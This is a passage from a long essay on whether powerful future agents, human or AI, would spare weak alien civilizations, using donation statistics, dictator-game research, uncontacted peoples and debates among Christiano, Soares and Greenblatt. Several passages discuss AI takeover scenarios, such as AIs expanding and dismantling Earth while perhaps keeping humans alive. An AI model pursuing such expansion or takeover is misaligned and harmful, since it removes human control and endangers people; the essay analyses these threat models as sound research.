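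Another comment on the Redwood Research post shows how much the effect of weak concern depends on what an AI must give up to act on it. The commenter imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself, but only 10 from a star it hands to humans. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars. It would therefore give up a solar system to keep humans alive, but it would give them nothing beyond what they needed. The commenter supposes that it would even slow its expansion for their sake, but galaxies move out of reach so quickly that a delay of about ten minutes would lose it eight million stars.

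Greenblatt is right that the kind of caring he describes exists. He observes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their belongings when leaving them alone would take so little. But if "weak concern" simply means being willing to spend a billionth of one's wealth, however large, premise 3 is true by definition, and the argument depends on premise 4. Human concern then has to grow with people's means, and merely liking the idea of aliens surviving isn't enough. As Yudkowsky's remark about Arnault's $77 illustrates, being able to afford something is no evidence of that kind of concern.

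Weak concern can turn into spending even when an agent's main goal has no diminishing returns. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, describes an AI whose value is, apart from a negligible extra term, U₁(1 + γU₂). U₁ is its main goal, such as the number of paperclips it makes, U₂ is a side goal that runs from 0 to 1, and γ is a small weight. The AI multiplies the two goals, whereas the linear owner adds them. An owner with values of this form gets R from taking the towns' star and (R − c)(1 + γ) from leaving it. She spares the towns whenever f = c/R is less than γ/(1 + γ), which is roughly γ. Because this threshold is a fixed share of R, the amount she is willing to give up rises with her wealth, even though she wants stars without limit.

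In Bostrom's own example, the AI holds 10¹¹ galaxies, γ is 0.1, and the side goal is the share of alien AIs that have built a certain object that takes few resources to make. He calculates that the AI would trade away up to 10⁹ galaxies to raise that share by one percentage point. By his formula the number should be 10⁸, since a tenth of one percent is at stake, but that is still a lot to give up for a minor goal. He adds that "a little motivation would go a long way" for humans, because some of what they value takes few resources to satisfy.

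Some people may care about killing in this multiplied way. A larger inheritance doesn't usually make someone feel better about learning that it came from a murder. If destroying the towns would spoil everything built afterwards, the loss grows with how much is built. We can only guess whether many people would feel this way about aliens they never met.

### Which wants run out

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call values "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely. They imagine a planner who cares mostly about consumers' desire for meat and slightly about animal welfare. In a poor economy, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the economy grows, she eventually discourages it. With enough growth, how much she cares about animals hardly matters, as long as she cares at least a little.

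The planner is equivalent to a logarithmic owner. The example assumes that consumers' wants become less urgent as they get richer, while the loss from giving up factory farming stays modest. Neither is guaranteed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. The world became far richer over that period, and people used part of the wealth to eat more meat. The planner's turning point may still come, but growth alone hasn't brought it about yet.

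Bostrom and colleagues conclude that it is important to secure "epsilon-magnanimity" in a very rich future, where epsilon is the mathematician's symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. When a state is poor, it makes little difference whether it gives 0.1% of its income to foreigners or nothing. When it is so rich that 0.1% would give everyone on Earth an excellent life, going from nothing to 0.1% matters far more than going from 0.1% to 10%. They don't predict that this generosity will happen by itself.

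There is some evidence that human wants level off. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten. Someone with linear returns on power would be indifferent. *No Easy Eutopia* gives a more extreme test, in which a person with linear values would give up a guaranteed good society that never leaves the solar system for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future across the reachable universe and extinction otherwise. Presumably very few people would take that bet.

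But weak concern leads to no spending if the owner has a stronger want that never levels off. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a ruler with $100 trillion who wants three things: ordinary comforts, simulated copies of herself, and flourishing civilizations of the kind everyone values. The value she gets from comforts is the square root of what she spends on them, so after x dollars, another dollar adds about 1/(2√x). A dollar spent on copies always adds 0.025, and a dollar spent on civilizations always adds 5 × 10⁻¹². She buys comforts until another dollar on them adds no more than a dollar on copies would, which happens at $400, and spends the rest on copies. She cares about the civilizations but spends nothing on them, and this would still be true if she had a billion times as much money.

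Forethought mentions other selfish wants like this. Some people might find 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. People can't act on most of these wants today because nobody can buy a galaxy. Their behavior around today's luxuries is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they would be satisfied once such things were for sale.

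The want that never levels off could also be altruistic. *Convergence and Compromise* presents the hopeful argument that selfish wants usually level off faster than altruistic ones, so a sufficiently rich person with even a weak wish to do good would spend nearly everything on it. In symbols, she maximizes ln x + ky, where x is the number of stars she keeps, y is the number she spends on doing good, and k is the small value she places on each star spent that way. She keeps 1/k stars and spends the rest on doing good. If k is 10⁻¹², she keeps ten galaxies and gives up almost 20 billion galaxies.

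This may not help the towns. At the margin, she now has linear returns on doing good. If she thinks of the towns as one more source of the same good, she will ask whether their star could do more good in some other use, such as supporting a larger number of happier beings. Applying a logarithm to the total doesn't change her choice, because ln(R − c + b) is larger than ln R only if b is greater than c, exactly as for the linear owner. Diminishing returns protect the towns only when they apply to whatever competes with the towns and not to the value of sparing them.

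Present-day giving doesn't fit the hopeful version very well. If people turned to altruistic wants as they satisfied their selfish ones, the share they give away should rise steeply with wealth. Forethought finds very little correlation between wealth and the share given, and possibly a negative one within rich countries. Billionaires own around $16 trillion. At a 5% real return, this yields $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6%.

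One would expect people who keep budgets to spend a roughly constant share on unselfish aims, and that would be enough for the towns. In its work on public goods, Forethought also thinks this pattern describes most people today, who rarely move money from themselves to charity when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they had assumed. A constant share can arise if a person acts like two parties bargaining with each other, one who cares only about her private aims and one who cares only about shared aims, as long as the returns for both follow the same kind of curve. If the private party has logarithmic returns and the other has linear returns, the unselfish share rises with wealth.

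Nobody knows whether these habits would survive if people became billions of times richer. Forethought considers it plausible that linear wants would then decide most spending, because a rich enough owner would already have satisfied the others. This may not matter for the towns' sunlight, since a linear owner would leave it alone even if b were very small. It would matter a great deal for room to expand and for anything that delayed the ships.

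### Too small to bother with

An owner can also value the towns enough and still fail to spare them. Greenblatt thinks it about 20% likely that small motives would be too weak to save people from the AIs' expansion. The Redwood Research post lists competition between different AIs, impatience and neglect as ways this could happen.

An impatient owner loses more by waiting. A patient owner who waits a month at the start loses about one part in 60 billion of what she could have reached. If she discounts the future by 1% a year, she loses about one part in 1,200 of everything she cares about. The danger is mainly to beings who live where the expansion begins. A star that her ships will reach in a million years is worth practically nothing to an impatient owner today, so she gives up practically nothing by promising to leave it alone, but for the same reason she may not care much about the towns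 around it either.

Neglect is a more familiar problem. According to Greenblatt, people and organizations are almost never good at pursuing goals that are extremely minor, take very few resources, and are unrelated to the rest of what they do. A shopper who would gladly pay an extra cent for bread from a farm that spares its hedgehogs won't spend ten minutes finding out which farm does. Her time is a transaction cost, an expense of arranging the purchase on top of its price. If t is that expense, the linear owner spares the towns only when b is greater than c + t. When c is the light of one small planet, t may well be larger than c, and calculations about starlight leave t out.

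There are reasons to expect t to be small for a spacefaring civilization. *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that highly capable AI delegates, with plenty of time to look for worthwhile deals, would make transaction costs extremely small compared with the gains. Greenblatt suspects that AIs in charge of a huge expansion would handle tiny priorities better than human organizations do. He thinks it possible but unlikely that they would care slightly about humans and never act on it. Ships that copy themselves would also help keep t small, because someone would need to write only once the instruction to go around inhabited planets, and every later ship would carry it.

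That makes the timing important. If the first ships leave with orders to dismantle every planet they find, the owner's mild wish to spare the towns has no effect until a correction reaches them. A signal sent a century after a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light would catch up with it about 10,000 years after launch. The ship would already have destroyed any towns it met before then.

Sparing the towns also takes more than one decision. The commenter who brought up the peaches made a related point about agents that choose with some randomness, usually picking what they value most but sometimes picking something else. Such an agent might preserve Earth if it could do so in a single move. If preserving Earth takes many steps, the agent could switch at any step to something it likes better. With a 40% chance of continuing at each step, it would complete a ten-step plan about once in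 10,000 attempts.

The towns are in this position for as long as they exist, because an owner who spares them can always change her mind and destroy them, which can't be undone. If the chance of that is one in a million per century, the towns have a 37% chance of still being there after 100 million years. An owner could protect them better by giving the guard around their star orders that she couldn't revoke, but she would have to care enough to give up that control.

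## How much people care about weak strangers

Christiano cited no figures for his claim that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on weak agents. We can't survey the future owners of the ships, but we have plenty of evidence about what people give away today, who receives it, and how governments treat people who can't defend themselves.

### What people give away

In *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026), the Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity, describes a survey of more than 60,000 people in 105 countries. In 2025, 61% of people gave money to good causes, and the average gift was 1% of income. If people reported their giving honestly, 1% is ten thousand times Christiano's millionth.

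Not all of this giving comes from concern for strangers. The foundation's *Donor Insights* counts money given directly to people in need (41% of the total), to charities (38%) and to religious organisations (21%). People give 1.7% of their income in countries where more than 80% feel a strong sense of belonging to their local community, and 0.6% where fewer than half do. Much of this generosity seems to depend on ties that people wouldn't have with an alien town.

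Figures for particular causes bear more directly on premise 4. According to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), religion received $152 billion of that total, international causes $33 billion, and the environment and animals together $25 billion. The last two amounts are about 0.11% and 0.08% of a roughly $30 trillion economy.

The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that its main donors gave $174.3 billion in foreign aid in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income. Donors respond to more than need. Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including the European Union's own funds, which is more than these donors gave directly to all the least developed countries combined. Total aid fell by 23.1% in one year, the largest drop on record. It would have to keep falling at that rate for about thirty years to reach a millionth of national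 income, so its current level doesn't threaten premise 4. The speed of the fall is more worrying, because the towns would need protection for millions of years.

For conservation, the United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* counts $220 billion spent in 2023 on "nature-based solutions", projects that protect or restore nature while also serving people. Governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes made up $82 billion of this. The rest includes sustainable farming and wastewater treatment, which people would want even if they cared nothing for other species.

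| What people pay for | Share | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| All giving to good causes, worldwide | 1% of income | 10,000 |
| Foreign aid | 0.26% of donors' national income | 2,600 |
| Nature-based solutions | about 0.2% of world output | 1,900 |
| American gifts to international causes | about 0.11% of US output | 1,100 |
| American gifts to the environment and animals | about 0.08% of US output | 800 |
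| Governments' domestic spending on biodiversity | about 0.07% of world output | 700 |

If one star in ten had life, leaving every inhabited planet its light and matter would take about three ten-millionths of all resources. The smallest share in the table is more than 2,000 times that. Aliens would presumably get only part of whatever people set aside for weak strangers, but a thousandth of the biodiversity share would still be enough. Sparing whole star systems would take a tenth of all resources, far more than any share in the table.

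People are also far more generous with land than with money. Governments have designated about 17% of the world's land as protected areas. But Joppa and Pfaff (2009) found in *High and Far* that these areas tend to be on high, steep ground a long way from roads and cities, where there is less to gain from clearing it. The 17% therefore overstates people's generosity, but the finding is fairly good news for the towns, because the builders can also leave them alone without losing much.

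### A stranger with no say

The dictator game is a laboratory version of the builders' choice. An experimenter gives one participant, the "dictator", some money, say $10, and lets her give any part of it to an anonymous stranger, who can't refuse or retaliate. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of 616 versions of the experiment. The dictators gave away about 28% on average. Around 36% of them gave nothing, 17% split the money equally, and 5% gave all of it.

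The towns already have something to lose, unlike the stranger in the basic game. Some experiments come closer to this case by letting the dictator take money from the stranger as well as give it. Engel found no significant effect of this option, but when Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reran his analysis, they found that it clearly reduces giving. Perhaps dictators who could have taken money feel that leaving it alone is decent enough.

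Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments in which the money starts out with the stranger and the dictator decides how much to take. Dictators were more generous to the stranger than in the ordinary game, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The builders would also be taking, since the planet starts out with its inhabitants, so they may be reluctant to take it even if they wouldn't give aliens a planet.

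Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) report less encouraging results in *Hardnose the Dictator*. When participants had earned the money by answering test questions, and not even the experimenters could see who gave what, about 95% gave nothing. Much of the generosity in ordinary dictator games may therefore depend on the money being unearned and on people being watched.

Even so, someone who gives nothing in these games may still care a little about the stranger. If the smallest possible gift is $1 out of $10, a person who would give up only a thousandth of her money for a stranger will keep everything, just like a person who would give up nothing. Dictator games can detect fairly strong concern, but not the much weaker concern in premise 4.

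### What people say about animals and aliens

Psychologists have also asked people directly how far their concern extends. Crimston, Bain, Hornsey and Bastian (2016) developed the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which lists 30 entities, including a family member, a chimpanzee, a chicken, an apple tree and a coral reef. Respondents place each one in an inner circle of moral concern, in an outer circle, on the fringes, or outside altogether. These placements score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so totals run from 0 to 90.

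Across six studies, people differed widely in their totals. Those with higher totals were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental aims ahead of their own or their country's interests, and to say they would give their lives for outsiders, animals or plants. In a later study in 36 countries, people who trusted others less had smaller moral circles.

That list has no aliens, but Waytz and colleagues (2019) included them in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*. They asked Americans to divide a fixed number of points among 16 groups, ranging outwards from immediate family. One of the outer groups was all animals in the universe, including alien lifeforms. Liberals gave more points to the outer groups than conservatives did. Because the points were limited, any given to aliens had to come from someone closer, which makes this a harsher test than the builders would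 face.

Kwon and colleagues (2018) asked about 500 Americans how they would react to the discovery of microbial life beyond Earth, and had another 256 read a real news report about either possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite or a synthetic life form made in a laboratory. Both groups used more positive than negative language in their responses. This suggests that most people wouldn't be hostile at first, at least towards microbes. But people can be pleased that alien life exists and still want its planet, and none of these respondents had to give anything up.

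### Peoples who want no visitors

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is probably the closest thing on Earth to the second planet. An estimated 50 to 200 people live there, on about 60 square kilometres, and they have long shot arrows at visitors. India, which governs the island, forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles of it. Indian officials used to visit and leave gifts, but they stopped in the 1990s. India did not prosecute any of the islanders for killing two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018.

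The island is about 18 millionths of India's land, so by area, India's treatment of this one people is enough to pass Christiano's test. The share of its wealth that India gives up is probably much smaller, since nobody seems to have much use for the island. The restraint is also fairly new. In 1880, a British officer, Maurice Portman, carried off six islanders, and the two adults soon fell ill and died.

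The same government plans a container port, an airport, a power station and a new town on Great Nicobar, about 500 kilometres to the south. The Shompen, a few hundred people who mostly avoid outsiders, live in the island's forest. In 2024, 39 genocide scholars warned India's president that the project would be a death sentence for them. The government says the project will not harm them. India leaves one isolated people alone where it has little to gain from their land, but it is taking a serious risk with the Shompen, whose land it has a lot to gain from.

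Other governments face the same temptation. In October 2025, Survival International, a group that campaigns for tribal peoples, counted 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries. It reported that logging threatened nearly 65% of them, mining around 40% and agribusiness around 20%, and warned that half could be wiped out within ten years. The count is uncertain. Brazil's agency for indigenous peoples, for example, has confirmed only 28 of the 114 isolated groups in its records. It is also too early to check the forecast.

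There is better independent evidence that the threats are real. In 2024, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, suspended its certification of a company logging near the Mashco Piro, an isolated people in Peru. In March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights announced that Ecuador had violated the rights of the Tagaeri and Taromenane, who live in and around Yasuní National Park, close to oil fields.

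In a 2023 referendum in Ecuador, about 59% of voters chose to stop oil drilling in part of Yasuní. The state oil company estimated the lost income at $13.8 billion over twenty years, or more than half a percent of national output each year. That share is over 5,000 times Christiano's millionth, although many voters were presumably thinking of the forest and the climate. The government has also been slow to close the wells.

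Foreigners had been less generous. In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave the same oil in the ground if the rest of the world paid it $3.6 billion, half of what it expected to earn from the oil. By the time it gave up in 2013, it had received about $13 million, less than a fifth of a millionth of one year's world output. Potential donors had reasons to hesitate, such as doubt that a later government would keep the promise, and many were already giving to other causes. Still, people who give away 1% of their income may give almost nothing to a particular group of weak strangers.

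### Caring nothing, or wishing harm

Critics of Christiano's claim point out how much kindness varies. Some people avoid stepping on insects, while others have organised genocides, and millions of ordinary people went along with them. On this view, kindness depends on whom people count as their own and can be zero towards everyone else. An average of 1% wouldn't protect the towns from an owner who gave nothing.

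People do vary in their generosity, but Christiano was talking about humanity collectively. If many people share control, the generous ones can keep the total above a millionth even when a third of the others give nothing. But if one person owns all the ships, the outcome depends heavily on how generous that person is.

Some people also prefer others to be worse off. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) let pairs of participants destroy each other's money for no personal gain. When participants had no retaliation to fear, they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions.

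This is a problem for an argument that relies on how little the builders would lose by sparing aliens. If they lose almost nothing by going around the towns, they also lose almost nothing by crushing them, so a slight fear or hatred of aliens could lead them to crush the towns as easily as slight kindness could lead them to go around. Premise 4 therefore requires concern to outweigh hostility. Outside the laboratory it probably does, since most people give something to good causes, while few spend money on hurting distant strangers who have done nothing to them. But most of the strangers they help are human, and aliens might frighten people more.

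### Harm that pays

People's harm to animals and nature is much easier to document than hostility toward them. UN News' *For every $1 spent protecting nature, $30 goes to destroying it* (2026) reports UNEP's comparison of $220 billion for nature-based solutions with $7.3 trillion for activities that damage nature. People likewise spend some money on protecting farm animals but vastly more on eating them. A critic can therefore accept that humans care a little about the interests of weak agents and still expect their other wants to outweigh that concern.

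Christiano replies, as he did about cows, that people do such harm for real gains but not for trivial ones. The details of the $7.3 trillion support him. According to UNEP, $2.4 trillion of it is public subsidy, mostly for fossil fuels, agriculture and water use, and the other $4.9 trillion is private finance for sectors such as utilities, industry and energy. Hardly anyone spends this money because they want forests to disappear. The 30 to 1 ratio reflects how much people want electricity and food, not how they would treat a forest if they gained nothing by clearing it.

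The egg industry is a harder case, because it looks like killing for a trivial gain. Hatcheries kill roughly 7 billion male chicks a year, because the chicks will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Machines can now identify male embryos before they hatch, which adds a cent or two to the price of an egg. Germany banned the killing from 2022, but it remains normal in most of the world.

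Someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay about €3 more a year for the chicks, which is a ten-thousandth of an income of €30,000. That is a hundred times Christiano's millionth, so a person could refuse to pay it and still be willing to give up enough for the towns.

Many shoppers have also never heard of the practice, so their purchases are little evidence of how much they would pay to end it. I doubt this makes the towns much safer, though, because the future owner of a galaxy may be just as ignorant of what her ships do.

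So Christiano's reply holds up for aliens who have nothing the builders particularly want, but not for aliens who are in the way. If the builders need a star's matter urgently, or if sparing its planets would delay the whole expansion, the towns' position will be more like that of the Shompen than that of the Sentinelese.

### How far the figures stretch

Someone today who gives $500 of her $50,000 income may be giving 1% of whatever she has, or she may want to help one child and then stop. Both motives lead to the same donation now, but they would lead to very different ones if she came to own a galaxy. Greenblatt had only the first kind of caring in mind.

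Comparisons between rich and poor people don't settle which rule is more common. *People in wealthy countries donate significantly less than low-income countries* (Charities Aid Foundation, 2025) reports that people gave 1.45% of their income in low-income countries and 0.7% in high-income ones. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which people of higher social class were slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively. Religion, taxes and public welfare also differ between these groups, so neither result shows what would happen if the same person became much richer.

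*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* tested how the size of a prize affects giving among comparable people. Before knowing whether they had won, 516 participants decided what fraction of a €5, €100 or €1,000 lottery prize they would donate. They promised a smaller fraction of larger prizes, but still promised roughly 20% when the prize was €1,000, about a month's pay for people their age.

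The largest prize in the experiment was 200 times the smallest. The reachable stars put out around 10³⁴ times as much energy as humanity uses today, which is about fifteen steps of that size. The experiment covers only one of these steps, so it doesn't establish how fast the fraction would fall over all fifteen, or whether it would keep falling at the same rate. If the fraction halved at each step, it would end up at about six millionths, which would be plenty for the towns. If it fell to a tenth at each step, it would end up at 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. With one inhabited system per galaxy, that would be enough to leave every inhabited planet its light, but not to spare whole star systems.

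The number of inhabited worlds creates a similar problem. In the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people feel the same way about aliens, they may set aside a fixed amount to spare them, however many inhabited worlds there are. That would be enough if life is rare, but might leave very little for each world if life is common.

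Finally, donation figures count all spending on behalf of others, whether or not the recipients want it. Soares doubts for a similar reason that humans are kind in the required sense. John Chau, the missionary who died on North Sentinel in 2018, had spent years preparing to bring Christianity to the islanders. He cared about them far more than most people do, but they would have been better off if he had stayed away.

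## Whether concern for aliens would mean leaving them alone

Someone else who cared about the people of North Sentinel Island might have brought them antibiotics and steel knives, or patrolled the sea to keep visitors like Chau away. Only the patrols would have left the islanders as they were. Premise 5 is that human concern for aliens would likewise leave them as they are.

Builders who care about the towns on the second planet could have four aims. The first is non-interference, which means bypassing the planet and leaving its inhabitants alone. The second is wish-granting, which means finding out what the inhabitants want and supplying it. The third is reform, which means changing how the inhabitants live, or what they want, to make them better or happier by human standards. The fourth is replacement, which means replacing the inhabitants with other beings whose lives seem more worthwhile.

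Under non-interference, the towns survive and stay free. The same is true under wish-granting, unless the inhabitants wish for something that ruins them. Reform keeps the inhabitants alive but takes away their control over their own development, and a thorough enough reform is hard to tell from replacement, which doesn't spare them at all. Premise 5 can therefore fail mildly, if humans meddle, or completely, if humans replace the inhabitants.

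### Teaching aliens about friendship

Soares expects the mild failure. In his reply to Christiano, he imagines humans meeting a young alien species. The humans could fulfil its desires, leave it alone to mature, or influence its development by teaching it "the meaning of friendship", and he guesses they would teach it. Similarly, he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually made the fish wiser and able to understand friendship.

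He concludes more generally that someone can value a thing and still not spend even a millionth of her resources on it, because a slightly better alternative is available. Suppose the owner of the ships values the towns at 100 stars if she leaves them alone and at 101 if she reforms them, and either choice means giving up one star. She gains a net 99 stars from leaving them alone and 100 from reforming them, so she reforms them. She would do the same if each choice took a billionth of a star, or if she owned a thousand times as many stars.

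This is a serious problem for the argument that sparing aliens would take few resources. Reform uses the same planet and takes about as few resources as leaving it alone, so the owner's wealth gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. The commenter who mentioned peaches and apples made a similar objection about AI. If very small motives can save Earth, then very small motives to remake Earth also matter, such as a wish to make it beautiful or to fill it with some other intelligent life. Greenblatt agreed that such motives are possible, but pointed out that an AI could destroy Earth while acting on them and still use a few resources to keep humans alive. Humans with plans for the second planet could likewise move its inhabitants into shelters.

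Soares foresees a compromise in which humans copy the alien civilization, fulfil the desires of one copy, and teach the other about friendship. He is sceptical because, although this would appeal to humans who wanted some of each outcome, those who simply thought teaching was better would teach both copies.

All this is a guess about human motives. Soares has written elsewhere that guiding weak young aliens might make the future drastically better, but that he is very unsure whether it would. He doesn't expect humanity's distant descendants to treat aliens cruelly, even aliens too weak to fight back. On his view, the towns would probably survive, but they would have human teachers.

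### Asking first, or staying away

Christiano thinks most people would ask a species whether it wanted their help, and would not go ahead if its members considered that help as bad as murder. He accepts that some utilitarians, acting without much reflection, might "help" in that way.

Soares replied that he meant a less obvious danger, which is that creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent may welcome every step of a change and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. He notes that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some would commit to them permanently if they could. The towns' residents might ask for an end to hard work, then for companions who never disagree with them, and then for a cure for the boredom that follows. Soares thinks that to avoid this, the helpers would have to work out what the aliens would want if they knew more and had thought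 for longer, which Yudkowsky calls their extrapolated volition. He suspects that humans who tried this would be tempted to skew the result towards friendship.

Christiano answered that people who try to respect someone's preferences usually give weight to autonomy and self-determination, and that they don't need a theory of extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone. Christiano and Soares are partly defending different claims. Christiano asks whether human help would be as bad for the aliens as death, while Soares asks whether the aliens would approve of the result after careful thought. Help could easily be better than death without winning that approval.

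Another commenter objected that the worst case is surely leaving the aliens alone. If he were worried about ruining their preferences, he would give them neither power nor wisdom. He also saw no reason he couldn't care about how the aliens would want to reflect, since that is also one of their preferences. He takes doing right by someone to mean roughly whatever that person would mean by it.

This answers the worry about careless wish-granting well, because it gives an uncertain helper something safe to do. It helps less against reform, since reformers are often certain. Fear of misjudging what the islanders wanted didn't keep Chau away, for example.

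Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the exchange, proposes strict non-intervention as a first approximation to Christiano's kindness, which means treating the aliens and their surroundings as a closed system, giving it some resources, and letting it run indefinitely. The next step is to ask which outside influences could enter without corrupting it. Nesov thinks that thinking in terms of preferences encourages people to meddle, because someone who sets out to satisfy preferences looks for ways to intervene and hates to leave any value unclaimed. He would rather ask what options one can offer without manipulating anybody. For example, the builders might put a library on the towns' moon and wait for someone to come and open it. Nesov admits that a closed system can still destroy itself.

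Canada's residential schools offer some evidence about which of these descriptions fits humans. From the 1880s to the 1990s, the government and churches ran these schools, which took about 150,000 Indigenous children from their families to make them Christian and teach them English or French. Many parents objected, and some hid their children, but the schools lasted more than a century. This counts against Christiano's claim that people drop a form of help when its recipients hate it. But concern was only one motive. The government also wanted to eliminate Indigenous peoples as separate nations and end its obligations to them.

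Brazil is a more encouraging case. For much of the twentieth century, its officials sought out isolated peoples and won them over with gifts, partly to protect them from settlers. This contact brought new diseases that killed large parts of many groups. In 1987, after people who cared about these groups had learned that contact was killing them, the government switched to a policy of leaving isolated peoples alone unless they were in danger or sought contact themselves.

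The builders might not learn the same lesson, because they could vaccinate everyone in the towns before first contact. Much human restraint towards isolated peoples depends on contact going badly. If it reliably went well by ordinary measures of health and wealth, the only reason left to stay away would be respect for the aliens' independence, and nobody knows how many people would find that sufficient.

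### Aliens who want to become paperclips

A commenter on Redwood Research's post about AI takeover described a planet of conscious beings who love paperclips but also have many other desires. Their children, if raised differently, would grow up to have some alien kind of fun. But according to the beings' establishment and conventional morality, the best future is to build a superintelligent paperclip-making machine and let it turn everyone, including the children, into paperclips. They wouldn't accept a heap of paperclips elsewhere as a substitute, just as humans wouldn't accept being turned into paperclips in exchange for a utopia on another world.

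One commenter didn't know what humanity would do about the aliens, but predicted that a significant faction would demand violent intervention. Another participant said he would probably favour getting rid of a vulnerable paperclip-lover found at the far edge of the galaxy.

Everyone on this planet dies if humans leave it alone, and dies sooner if humans grant the inhabitants' wishes. The inhabitants already have replacement in mind. Only reform keeps anyone alive, so humans can't spare these aliens by leaving them alone.

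Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* discusses how to treat beings with different values, such as "Clippy", an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. He argues that liberal societies let people do odd things with what is theirs. He imagines a law-abiding human sect that fills its garages and warehouses with paperclips, and compares living beside it to living beside stamp collectors or Mormons. He calls a wish to control what others do in their own space a "meddling preference". But liberal societies do intervene in that space when someone inside it is violating another person's boundaries, as in child abuse or genocide. The paperclip-lovers' children, and any adults who would rather live, have a claim to rescue on the same grounds.

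Humans could rescue them without reforming everyone. They could offer passage to whoever wanted to leave, take the children, and let consenting adults do as they liked with their own bodies. But humans would still have to stop the machine, because it wouldn't stay on one planet. Another commenter thought that if attacking turned out to be easier than defending, humans probably wouldn't let aliens have a superintelligent AI anyway.

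It is also doubtful that such a species would exist, since evolution tends to remove creatures that want to die out. The participant who raised this doubt suggested the Aztecs, or Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, as more realistic models of a society that outsiders might judge unfit to continue. These cases are harder in one way, because many of the people were victims who presumably wanted their society to survive in some other form.

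### Aliens who eat their children

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) contains the best-known example of aliens whom it seems wrong to leave alone. In the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human crew meets a crystalline species whose members eat most of their own children. The children are conscious and die slowly, and the adults regard eating them as the foundation of morality.

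The humans decide that they have to intervene, but Carlsmith notes that they look for ways to save the children while preserving the aliens' culture. He also discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped among slow-moving aliens and taking over their world. Carlsmith notices that Yudkowsky made this tempting by giving the aliens wars or something like factory farming, rather than a boring way of spending their time. People seem to feel entitled to take over someone else's world only when someone there is being harmed.

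That mildly supports premise 5, because it suggests that humans would tolerate aliens who were merely strange. But most civilizations may have victims. Outsiders who took animal suffering seriously would have plenty of reason to intervene on Earth, and the towns on the second planet might have slaughterhouses too. An exception for serious harm could cover nearly every inhabited planet, especially if humans judge by standards they met only recently.

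In the second half of the story, a more advanced species that has abolished its own suffering is appalled to find that humans let their children feel pain, and proposes to change humanity. It would also change the child-eaters so that they ate their young before the young became conscious, and in return it would adopt some values from both species. The plan is considerate by the advanced species' own standards and would kill nobody. In one of the two endings, humans destroy one of their own inhabited star systems to keep the advanced species from reaching the rest of humanity.

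The towns might feel the same way about friendship lessons. A reader who sides with the crew against the child-eaters, and then with humanity against the painless species, needs a principle that separates the two interventions. Carlsmith's distinction offers one, because the child-eaters kill others who want to live. But the painless aliens could reply that human children have no say in whether they feel pain.

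### Animals in pain

One reader of the story asked why humans should object to the child-eaters when they don't want to make lions eat vegetables, even though the lions' prey is much more like us. Some philosophers do think that humans have a reason to change lions. In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), Jeff McMahan argued that humans would have a moral reason to gradually replace carnivorous species with herbivorous ones if they could do it without causing more harm than good. In *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010), Oscar Horta argued that suffering outweighs happiness in nature because most animals have far more young than can survive. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season. If the population is stable, only about two of her offspring live to breed, and if the young that hatch can suffer, nearly all of them have short lives that end badly.

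Other philosophers oppose such projects. In *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka (2011) treat communities of wild animals somewhat like sovereign nations, with a right to their territory and to run their own lives. They accept some outside help, such as protection from certain natural disasters, but not a campaign to end predation. Many people also oppose intervention because ecosystems are complicated, and removing predators could leave prey to starve.

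That practical objection would be much weaker for people who can rebuild star systems. With better technology, they might meet McMahan's condition that the cure mustn't be worse than the disease. They could test a change on simulated ecosystems, or regulate births so that herbivores didn't outgrow their food supply.

Stronger concern for animals makes people less likely to leave an alien biosphere alone. People who don't care about animals might leave an alien forest standing because they like forests and lose almost nothing by keeping one. People who care a great deal about each animal in it will see billions of painful deaths a year and want to stop them. Some would alter the predators. Others might conclude that no reform would be enough and want to replace the forest with a few well-kept gardens of happy animals. So the high concern for others that supports premise 4 also makes premise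 5 doubtful for biospheres.

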